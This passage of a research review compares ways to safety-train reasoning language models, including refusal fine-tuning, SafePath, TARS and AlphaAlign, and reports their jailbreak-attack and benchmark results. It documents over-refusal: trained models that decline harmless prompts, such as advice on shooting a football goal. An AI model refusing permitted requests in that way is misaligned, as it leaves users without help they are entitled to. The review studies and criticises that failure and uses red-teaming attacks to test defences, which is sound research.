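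Familiar text might do less damage because the SFT loss corrects a model most where an example differs from what the model would have written. A trace in the model's usual style differs mainly where the reasoning turns towards refusal. Unfamiliar text requires large corrections throughout, which can disturb parameters that the model also uses for mathematics.

The dataset has 15,000 examples, of which 10,000 are plain harmful requests and 5,000 are jailbreaks. The researchers instructed R1 to check each request for illegal or unethical intent and refuse clearly if it found any, and they discarded responses without an explicit refusal. They had considered giving R1 a written policy, as in deliberative alignment, but found that R1 sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a less restricted category and then complied. The simpler instruction was enough because they chose only plainly unacceptable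 requests.

They then trained five distilled models for a single pass. The reasoning column averages MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The PAIR column gives the StrongREJECT harm score, from 0 to 1, under that attack. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model fully answered.

| Distilled model | Reasoning: before → after | PAIR harm: before → after | XSTest: before → after |
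|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 40.8% → 38.8% | 0.48 → 0.02 | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 59.5% → 58.5% | 0.61 → 0.11 | 90.0% → 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 55.4% → 54.6% | 0.71 → 0.25 | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 68.0% → 69.1% | 0.72 → 0.15 | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0% → 69.9% | 0.73 → 0.27 | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The paper's averages look slightly better because they include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by one or two points for four of the five models. LiveCodeBench scores fell for all five, by one to six of its 166 problems. Each drop is within the noise, but a drop in all five suggests a small real loss in coding, though one much smaller than the losses in *Safety Tax*.

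The over-refusal is much worse. The 7-billion-parameter model went from answering nine in ten harmless XSTest prompts to one in ten, though Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals slight. They suspect the cause is the lack of harmless requests in the training data. Mathematics and science benchmarks cannot reveal this problem because their questions rarely look dangerous.

### Short traces

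If a model needed long traces in its own style to protect its reasoning, short traces written by a different model should do more damage. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested this in the experiment whose safety results are described above. The table shows the average length of the training responses and the four models' average accuracy afterwards on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

| Traces in the training data | Average length in tokens | Reasoning accuracy |
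|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 64.8% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, without safety instructions | 566 | 64.0% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, with the RealSafe-R1 instruction | 435 | 65.1% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse at once and not waver | 397 | 62.7% |
| Short traces by GPT-4o | 155 | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o working through a list of eight kinds of harm | 176 | 64.1% |
| No traces, one fixed refusal | 17 | 56.0% |

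GPT-4o's traces were less than half as long as R1's and came from a different kind of model, yet they reduced reasoning accuracy no more than R1's did. They also protected about as well as R1's best traces in the attack results above. Only the data without traces caused a large average loss in accuracy, and nearly all of it was in two of the four models. However, the Llama model lost four to five points with GPT-4o's short traces and with R1's strictest ones.

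Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared short and long traces and found the same steps in both: identifying what the user wants, checking it against the rules, and deciding. The longer traces also contain speculation, for example that the user may just be curious, but this rarely changes the decision. Recognising a plainly harmful request takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

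This weakens the case for long traces that cite a policy, at least for the requests in these tests. All 50 test questions were harmful, and a model can recognize that without detailed rules. A written policy could matter more for borderline requests, where the right response depends on a distinction the model would not draw by itself.

### An eight-token opening

SafePath goes further and trains only the opening of the trace. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, fine-tuned models to begin the trace with "Let's think about safety first" whenever a request is harmful. The phrase is eight tokens long. If $s_1, \dots, s_8$ are its tokens and $x$ is a harmful prompt, the safety loss is

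$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, s_{<k})\right]$$

No example shows the model how to continue, so it has to finish the trace and answer with the abilities it already has. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 400 harmful prompts, with only 3,200 tokens to learn in total. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems with full solutions. Both runs took under five minutes.

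The first two columns of results show harmful responses and successful attacks, so lower is safer. The rest show accuracy.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | PAIR | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | 49.2% | 66.3% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Direct refusals | 26.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% | 38.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 7B | SafeChain | 32.5% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 49.5% | 43.3% |
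| Qwen 7B | SafePath | 10.4% | 27.5% | 94.4% | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama 8B | None | 37.3% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama 8B | Direct refusals | 20.8% | 88.5% | 86.6% | 41.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 8B | SafeChain | 17.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% | 43.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 8B | SafePath | 0.0% | 26.3% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

SafePath was the safest option for both models and preserved most of their reasoning, but the Llama model solved 32 fewer MATH-500 problems after SafePath training, a larger drop than either of the other methods caused. The comparison somewhat favours SafePath, because it trained for 100 steps or fewer while the other methods trained for 10,000, which gave them more opportunity to damage reasoning. The StrongREJECT figures come from only 60 prompts.

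Accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the opening. Jeung and colleagues trained the Llama model in the same way to open with "I think it's a harmful request", and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 47.6%. With an opening that refuses outright, it was 75.8%. In one example, these models responded to a harmless problem about exchange rates by writing their opening and then stopped reasoning. The model trained with SafePath also began by mentioning safety, but then solved the problem.

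This suggests that training on direct refusals reduces reasoning accuracy so much because the model learns to cut its trace short, even on problems that need a long one. Timing data fit this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model took 1,056 seconds to complete the AIME test before training on direct refusals and 171 seconds afterward.

Jeung and colleagues also tested the safety phrase without any training, by inserting it at the start of the trace. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the StrongREJECT score from 49.2% to 14.8% and barely changed average reasoning accuracy, which went from 65.3% to 64.7%. The distilled models evidently contain much of the knowledge needed to recognise a harmful request but often fail to use it. A long trace that cites a policy may therefore work largely by making the model check whether a request is safe.

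### Why the results differ

The table compares the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. The last column gives the change in each study's average reasoning score. For SafePath, that average covers the three benchmarks above.

| Study and data | Models | Examples | Learning rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 1,000, five passes | $5\times10^{-5}$ | −30.9 |
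| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 1,000, five passes | $5\times10^{-5}$ | −7.1 |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, R1 traces | five distilled models | 15,000, one pass | $5\times10^{-6}$ | −1.9 to +1.2 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues, short traces | three distilled models and Qwen3-14B | 1,100 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | −4.4 to +1.8 |
| Jeung and colleagues, SafePath | two distilled models | 400 or 80 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | −1.3 and −2.0 |

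The number of examples does not explain the gap, because RealSafe-R1's models lost far less reasoning accuracy despite training on three times as many, counting repeats. They were trained on 15,000 examples once, while the models in *Safety Tax* were trained on 1,000 examples five times.

The learning rate is a more likely cause, since it was ten times higher in *Safety Tax*. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied it for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ made reasoning markedly worse without improving safety. At $5\times10^{-6}$, accuracy stayed stable whether they used 100 or 2,000 safety examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the higher rate from *Safety Tax* in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from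 100 to 600.

Xie and colleagues also tested the argument about familiar text directly. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, rewrite safety examples in its own words, then trained it on them. Its average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before any safety training. Accuracy fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. R1-ACT is a dataset whose traces follow three fixed steps, including an assessment of harm. Accuracy was 21.1% with its original data and 42.3% with the rewritten version. With STAR-1, it was 40.7% with the original data and 44.1% with the rewritten version.

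Rewriting therefore helped a lot with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but only slightly with STAR-1. The first two datasets use a fixed sentence or a fixed structure. Rewriting may have made them more varied, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the improvement. The 17-point loss with STAR-1 is far larger than the loss of at most 3 points that its makers measured. Besides the high learning rate, the choice of model may have contributed. The model learned to reason from about a thousand examples, while DeepSeek's distilled models had 800,000, so its reasoning may be easier to overwrite. The test also cut off responses at 5,000 tokens, which penalises models that write long traces.

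How the training changes the parameters matters too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three distilled models on DirectRefusal with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r = 1$, training adjusts only 2,000 numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, instead of a million. Setting $r = 1$ was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level. Even training on direct refusals therefore need not ruin a model's reasoning. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, against which training without real traces has tended to protect least.

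Adding ordinary reasoning data explains little of why some models lost more accuracy than others. RealSafe-R1 used none and lost little, and SafePath's 7-billion-parameter model lost less without mathematics problems than the Llama model did with them. Harmless requests serve to limit over-refusal. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left the 100 harmless requests out of their training data, over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%, but reasoning accuracy hardly changed.

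Finally, measurement noise is large enough to hide or create a loss of a few points. Before any safety training, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 in the SafePath study and 62.2% in the RealSafe-R1 study. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that running this model on different hardware could change its score by 6 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, so the test may partly measure recall. Small differences can also reverse between studies. The STAR-1 paper reported a loss for the 7-billion-parameter model and a gain for the 32-billion-parameter one, while Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that STAR-1 gave a gain of 0.5 points for the smaller model and a loss of 2.9 for the larger.

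The large accuracy losses in *Safety Tax* came from training hard on refusals with little or no reasoning, or from training a model whose reasoning was fragile. Training on proper reasoning traces at a low learning rate usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most, and these experiments are too noisy to show whether it lowers accuracy at all. None of them used RL, and Huang and colleagues explicitly left open whether a safety reward would cause the same loss.

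## Mid-2025: reinforcement learning with safety rewards on open models

In July 2025, two research groups published safety RL methods and tested them on small open models. TARS, from Carnegie Mellon University, first fine-tunes the model briefly on reasoning traces, then runs RL on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. AlphaAlign, from universities in China, Singapore and the United States, uses no example traces. Both methods made models safer without a large rise in over-refusal. The TARS study also found that RL did better than trace fine-tuning on the same prompts.

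Both groups started from chat models, which do not write long traces, so their results cannot show whether a safety reward lowers a reasoning model's accuracy as much as fine-tuning can.

### A short warm start

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, applied TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) to the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. To teach the model to write reasoning traces, they took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public collections and had DeepSeek-R1 respond to each four times. They discarded empty traces, which left about 3,600 examples for SFT.

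They used R1's responses to teach the model the form of careful reasoning, such as considering what a user intends, so the responses did not have to be perfectly safe. They relied on RL to reinforce the reasoning that led to safe answers. They kept the training on R1's responses light, with three passes at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$.

The model often reasoned badly after this stage. In one example, a user asks for an interest rate for payday loans that maximises profit without breaking the law. In its trace, the model gives a legal maximum of 36% and then chooses a slightly higher rate, such as 38% or 39%.

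After RL, models with a heavier warm start were less able to combine safety with few refusals, and they covered a narrower range of trade-offs between the two. Kim and colleagues think heavy SFT makes the model's responses too uniform, leaving RL few distinct responses to select from. To test this, they had each version of the warm-started model write eight responses to every harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model used in RL.

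| Learning rate | Passes | Average score of the eight | Best score of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 3 | 0.893 | 0.947 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ (TARS) | 3 | 0.912 | 0.950 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 6 | 0.849 | 0.912 |

They take the highest best-response score as a sign of diversity, but the gap between the best and average responses measures variety more directly. That gap is smallest for the TARS setting (0.038) and largest after heavy SFT (0.064). The warm start contained only harmful prompts, and the figures better fit the simpler explanation that heavy training on those prompts made the model worse at answering harmless ones before RL began.

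### Prompts and rewards

The RL stage used 2,000 prompts. Some of the harmful ones came from public collections. Kim and colleagues found the rest through rainbow teaming, an automated search for prompts that the warm-started model handled badly. For each combination of 10 risks and 12 styles, such as slang, role play and misspelling, the search keeps the most effective prompt it finds.

Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. The other half came from the easier part of OR-Bench, whose prompts look harmful but are not. Kim and colleagues call these ambiguous prompts.

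The reward depends on the kind of prompt. For harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. Let $m$ be the highest of these scores. For harmless prompts, a reward model trained on general preferences gives the answer a helpfulness score $h$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

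$$r = f \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(h) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output marks the start and end of the trace correctly and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted output therefore earns nothing, however safe or helpful it is. The threshold of 0.1 gives the model some freedom to vary its answers without losing reward. Neither scorer sees the trace.

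### One group of responses

TARS trains with GRPO and eight outputs per prompt. To illustrate the reward with a smaller group, suppose a harmful prompt produces four outputs. Two refuse, each with a moderation score below 0.1. A third gives a vague but partly harmful answer and scores 0.4. The fourth complies fully and scores 1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, respectively.

The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are

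$$\frac{1-0.65}{0.41}\approx 0.86,\quad 0.86,\quad \frac{0.6-0.65}{0.41}\approx -0.12,\quad \frac{0-0.65}{0.41}\approx -1.59$$

Training makes both refusals more likely and the compliant output much less likely. It hardly affects the vague answer, because its reward is close to the group's average. Later in training, the same vague answer might appear alongside three refusals. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, and the vague answer's advantage is −1.73. So the penalty on a mildly unsafe answer grows as the model becomes safer.

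Suppose all four outputs are refusals. One refusal comes after a trace that identifies the danger and covers what the user might legitimately need. The others come after a single line of reasoning or an empty trace, which still passes the format check if its start and end marks are in place. All four receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not favour the better reasoning.

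### Collapse into refusal

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments that used only harmful prompts. The reward quickly approached its maximum, and the responses became much shorter. In mathematics, by contrast, models usually write longer responses as RL improves them.

Equal rewards explain why the collapse persisted, but they cannot have started it. It probably started because short traces led to refusals more reliably early in training, when some outputs still complied, so RL reinforced short traces along with the refusals. The model ended up with the shortest style of reasoning in its warm-start data. When that data included empty traces, the model stopped reasoning altogether, so the researchers removed those traces.

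The collapsed model also refused harmless requests. In one example, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football. The model reasons that another player could be injured, concludes that it is "better to err on the side of caution", and gives no instructions. A TARS model trained on half harmful and half harmless prompts reasoned for longer and answered the question. Its advice was poor, including a tip to aim for the top of the crossbar, but the answer would pass a test of over-refusal.

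Jin and colleagues had avoided this effect while training only on harmful requests, but their run was very short and included a bonus for reasoned refusals. TARS has no such bonus and relies on adding harmless prompts. Responses to these prompts vary in quality and therefore in reward, which gives the model an incentive to reason longer. Because the same parameters produce its traces for harmful prompts, longer reasoning can carry over to them. Responses did get longer as the share of harmless prompts rose.

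The ambiguous prompts further reduced refusals without reducing safety. The evidence for using two separate rewards is weaker. When Kim and colleagues scored harmful prompts with the general reward model as well, the resulting models fell on about the same trade-off curve. Separate rewards mainly produced a wider range of models along that curve, including safer ones that refuse more.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

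To separate the effect of RL from that of reasoning, the researchers trained models in four ways on the same prompts with a similar amount of computation.

| Method | Model writes a trace | Training responses | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS | yes | its own | rewards |
| RL without traces | no | its own | rewards |
| SFT | yes | eight per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 | imitation |
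| DPO | yes | eight per prompt, ranked with the TARS reward | preferred and rejected pairs, plus imitation |

Three of the methods began with the warm-started model. For RL without traces, Kim and colleagues repeated the warm start with the traces removed. They ran each method with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the training mixture, giving a curve for each method instead of a single point. With a single point, one method can look safer than another just because its developers chose a more cautious mixture.

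They measured safety on HarmBench as the average share of harmful requests each model withstood under four kinds of attack. They measured over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest. They scored only the text after the reasoning trace, or the whole output if the trace never ended.

TARS had the best average trade-off between safety and refusal, followed by RL without traces and then SFT with traces. The reward therefore mattered more than the traces in this experiment, though combining them worked better than using either alone. Under one of the attacks, however, SFT was safer than RL without traces.

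Kim and colleagues give the curves only as charts, but they report some exact figures for the TARS and SFT models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Averaged over two of the attacks, 94% of the TARS model's responses with a completed trace were safe, compared with 78% of the SFT model's.

Raising the share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer and more likely to refuse, but had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models. Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT fits the training prompts too closely and generalises poorly to new ones.

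Two attempts to improve the SFT baseline did not make the models much safer. One kept the eight highest-reward responses out of 16 generated for each prompt. The other trained for twice as many passes with the harmful prompts from the warm start.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The SFT baseline may still have been weaker than it needed to be. Its learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times that of the warm start and six times the rate in *Safety Tax*. The extra experiments went no lower than $1\times10^{-4}$, a rate that Kim and colleagues call heavy for the warm start. They also found that the learning rate affected SFT more than the choice of responses or the amount of training. Small models can tolerate higher rates than large ones, but a much lower rate was an obvious thing to try.

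The traces were also weak and, like SafeChain's, cited no policy. In the experiment by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, traces that R1 wrote without safety instructions had protected models far less than traces it wrote after being told to consider safety. The TARS study therefore shows that RL can beat imitation of ordinary R1 traces, but not that it would beat SFT on a dataset such as STAR-1, where an instruction, a policy and a strict filter had already improved the traces.

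However, TARS achieved its results after a warm start on the same kind of trace. The examples for RL could be imperfect because the reward could correct them later, whereas SFT can at best match the quality of its data. RL also took more computation. Each run took five to ten hours on four GPUs, or 20 to 40 GPU-hours, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 needed about 6 GPU-hours for a model five times as large, although it used different hardware and the figure excludes generating the traces.

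The researchers tested the reasoning ability of the four models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, using GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro and averaging 10 to 20 responses per question. TARS did better than SFT and DPO. It scored slightly higher than the original chat model on GPQA and MATH-500 and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. All the models scored low, as expected of a small chat model with no special training in mathematics. Because such a model has little mathematical skill to lose, we can't predict from these scores what would happen to a distilled reasoning model.

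All the matched comparisons used a single base model with 1.5 billion parameters. At least for models of this size, the recipe left room for improvement. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) later introduced a method that scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for its reproduction of TARS's reward.

### Longer reasoning on less obvious requests

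Kim and colleagues argue that TARS works because the model learns to think longer about harder cases. On SORRY-Bench, which groups requests by type, they found that its traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech, 306 for crimes, 372 for potentially inappropriate topics and 457 for advice that a professional should give.

This ordering fits the claim, since requests for hate speech are usually easy to recognise. But the longer traces may instead reflect how much the model had to write, since a long answer needs more planning than a refusal. Answers grew even faster than traces, from 165 tokens for hate speech to 609 for professional advice.

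The researchers also projected the models' internal states for harmless XSTest prompts and for attack prompts onto a plane and measured the gap between the two groups. Their project page, *TARS* (2025), reports a gap of 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without traces. They suggest that TARS models distinguish the two kinds of prompt before they begin to reason. But RL without traces did better overall than SFT and DPO despite having the smallest gap, so the gap is a poor guide to how safely a model behaves.

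### AlphaAlign

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the warm start. It put each training prompt into a template that tells the model to assess the question's safety first and then answer in a separate section. If the question is unsafe, the model should answer with a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The template contains no policy and no example of safety reasoning.

The safety part of the reward needs only a label for each prompt, harmful or harmless, and a program that looks for refusal phrases in the answer. Let $V_f$ be 1 if the output has the right format and $V_r$ be 1 if the answer contains a refusal phrase, and let both be 0 otherwise. With positive weights $r_f$ and $r_a$, the safety reward is

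$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{harmful prompt} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

If both weights are 1, a well-formatted response to a harmful prompt earns a reward of 2 if it refuses and 1 if it complies. A well-formatted response to a harmless prompt earns 0 if it refuses and 1 if it answers. The model therefore cannot maximise its reward by refusing everything, which guards against the collapse that Kim and colleagues saw.

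A second reward encourages good answers to harmless prompts. A reward model scores the helpfulness of each answer in a group, and the scores are standardised as in GRPO. Above-average answers receive their standardised score as a bonus, while refusals and below-average answers receive none.

For example, three answers with helpfulness scores of 1, 2 and 3 have standardised scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Their total rewards are 1, 1 and 2.22. If Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had counted negative scores too, the weakest answer would have received $1 - 1.22 = -0.22$, less than the 0 for refusing. Setting negative scores to zero ensures that even a mediocre answer to a harmless question gets a higher reward than a refusal.

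The training data consisted of 3,000 harmful prompts (half of them disguised), 3,000 ordinary instructions, and XSTest. The researchers used PPO with eight responses per prompt and report that fewer than 200 training steps were enough.

### Results for AlphaAlign

The table shows three chat models before and after safety training. The attack columns give the average success rate across four sets of jailbreak prompts, so lower is safer. The harmless columns give accuracy on CoCoNot questions that are safe to answer but resemble requests a model should decline. All figures are percentages.

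Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared AlphaAlign against SFT on direct refusals and against SCoT, a form of trace fine-tuning. They also tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful text.

| Training | Qwen 3B: attacks | Harmless | Llama 3B: attacks | Harmless | Qwen 7B: attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 88.9 | 11.7 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 96.3 |
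| Direct refusals | 11.7 | 86.5 | 8.3 | 84.4 | 1.2 | 87.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.4 | 87.3 | 3.5 | 93.1 | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| SCoT | 10.8 | 74.9 | 6.2 | 76.8 | 1.8 | 89.4 |
| AlphaAlign | 3.9 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 91.3 | 0.2 | 93.1 |

AlphaAlign gave the lowest average attack success rate for every model. It also led to much less over-refusal than SCoT on the two smaller models. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on harmless questions fell by about three points. Circuit breakers gave higher accuracy on these questions than AlphaAlign for two of the three models.

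The comparison with SCoT agrees with the TARS study, but it is less controlled. The SCoT models were trained on more data, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not try to match the amount of computation. They also tested AlphaAlign every ten steps during training and kept the best checkpoint, which can make the results look better than those of a typical run.

The judge may also favour AlphaAlign, because it checked for refusal phrases before using Llama Guard, and AlphaAlign's reward had trained the models to produce those phrases. Phrase matching also causes errors. The list includes "I can't", so a friendly letter containing "I can't wait to see you" would count as a refusal. It also includes "I'm sorry", so a harmful answer that begins with those words could count as one too. The template limits such errors by giving the model a standard wording for refusals.

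The effect on general ability varied by model. The *AlphaAlign* abstract describes general performance as maintained or improved. On GSM8K, the two Qwen models gained 4.4 and 2.9 points, but the Llama model lost 8.3. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. All three models gained on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers. However, AlphaAlign's helpfulness reward had trained them for a similar kind of judgement. Without that reward, safety was about the same but general ability was worse.

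GSM8K is an easy test, so even the gains are weak evidence about how the models would perform on competition mathematics. The researchers did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources.

### What the model must already know

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model has to learn the safety policy. Kim and colleagues assume that a model has already learned ideas about safety and ethics from its training text and mainly lacks the habit of reasoning about them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume that it can also reason about them, given a suitable prompt and a reward for the right decision.

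AlphaAlign's best evidence is the AlphaAlign-Zero experiment, which applied the safety reward alone to Qwen2.5-3B, a model that had not been through Alibaba's instruction and safety training. The model became safer than Alibaba's chat version, and its over-refusal kept falling during training. SafePath's results with distilled models support the same conclusion. But AlphaAlign-Zero still needed labelled prompts, so the model may have learned part of the distinction from the labels.

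For RL to work, the model must refuse harmful requests often enough to earn rewards, not just recognize that they are harmful. If it refuses a harmful prompt 5% of the time, the chance that a group of eight responses contains no refusal is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. If it refuses half the time, the chance is only 0.4%. AlphaAlign's template raises the initial refusal rate by describing the expected response. TARS benefited from starting with a chat model that had some safety training.

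Safety RL would be harder to start from DeepSeek's distilled models than from the chat model that TARS used. In the STAR-1 study, that chat model had more than twice the safety rate of the distilled model of the same size. Safety RL on a distilled model may therefore need a warm start that teaches refusal as well as the form of a reasoning trace.

A model also cannot infer what a particular developer wants from general knowledge of harm. STAR-1's policy on self-harm, for example, requires compassion and a helpline number. Neither reward would teach this, because TARS gives the highest score to any answer that the moderation tool rates as harmless, and AlphaAlign checks only whether the model refused.

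The two rewards can score the same good response differently. In an example from the TARS study, a user requests an Instagram post that promotes binge eating and vomiting as a way to lose weight. The model instead explains the health risks and suggests a balanced diet, exercise and a therapist. TARS's reward can be high for an answer like this. AlphaAlign's program would find no refusal phrase in it and give it the same safety reward as a response containing the post.

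## December 2025: both methods on the same prompts

The TARS study compared RL and SFT on the same prompts, but it used a small chat model and traces that cited no policy. In December 2025, Jia and colleagues published a comparison that used both methods to train models that could already reason well on the 1,000 prompts in STAR-1. RL made the models safer than SFT did and preserved their reasoning about as well or slightly better. However, RL's advantage was small compared with the differences between SFT datasets, and the tests could not show whether the models had better judgement or were just readier to refuse.

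### The models

The first model is DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which many of the earlier studies also used. The second is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can either write a trace before answering (its thinking mode) or answer directly. The third, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far instead of comparing every new token with all the earlier ones.

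Qwen3-8B uses the same parameters with thinking on or off, so comparing the two modes directly tests how writing a trace affects safety. Jia and colleagues found the model less safe in thinking mode. Its score on AttaQ's deception questions was 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with it on. On the same questions, the gap was much larger between the distilled model (0.35) and an ordinary Qwen chat model (0.91), but those two models also had different training.

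The drop in thinking mode agrees with SafeChain, which found that an empty trace made the distilled models much safer. Longer outputs may again explain part of the drop, though. The comparison of training methods used Qwen3-8B in thinking mode.

### How the RL worked

For SFT, the models imitated STAR-1's traces and answers. For RL, Jia and colleagues used only STAR-1's prompts. Each model wrote its own traces and answers, and a reward model scored each trace together with its answer.

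The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has no written safety policy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they trained it on 26 million pairs of responses, each with one response labelled as better. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the training treats the probability that response $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

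where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the better response, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. The model scored 96.7% on the safety questions in one benchmark for reward models and 82.8% on the harmlessness questions in another.

A score like this can be higher for a considerate refusal than for a curt one. AlphaAlign's check for refusal phrases could not make that distinction. In one example, a user wants to do "something bad" to a classmate who wished them dead. After RL, the distilled model notes in its trace that the user may be hurt or confused. It then declines to help and suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor.

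The RL algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares each response with the whole batch instead of with others to the same prompt. If $R$ is the reward for an output and $k_i$ is the KL penalty at token $i$, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mathrm{mean}(A)}{\mathrm{std}(A)}, \qquad A_t = R - \beta\sum_{i\ge t} k_i$$

with the mean and standard deviation computed over the batch. Jia and colleagues describe the reward as token-level, but the Skywork model gives one score to a whole response. Only the KL penalty varies from token to token.

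### Reasoning-to-Defend as a baseline

The study also fine-tuned the models on SafeChain and R2D-R1. R2D-R1 is based on *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to teach ordinary chat models to reason about safety. The distilled R1-70B model wrote traces for everyday instructions and harmful requests. Each step of a trace ends with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. Llama Guard helped assign the markers.

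Zhu and colleagues added a second loss to SFT, called contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), to make the model better at choosing the marker. If the model gives probability $p^+$ to the correct marker and $p^-$ to the opposite one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma(\log p^+ - \log p^-) = -\log\frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the loss is $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29.

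The method worked well on chat models. PAIR attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model succeeded 62% of the time before training and 0% of the time afterwards. When the model was trained with SFT but without CPO, they succeeded 8% of the time. The Llama-based models became more likely to refuse harmless XSTest prompts, while the Qwen and Mistral models hardly changed.

CPO compares two markers at the end of a step, whereas DPO compares two whole responses. CPO's results are therefore weak evidence of how DPO would have performed, although Jia and colleagues treat CPO as an example of preference optimisation, the family that includes DPO.

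### Results

Both benchmarks in the table give safer models higher scores.

| Training | AttaQ: distilled Qwen 7B | AttaQ: Qwen3-8B | AIR-Bench: distilled Qwen 7B | AIR-Bench: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
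| RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

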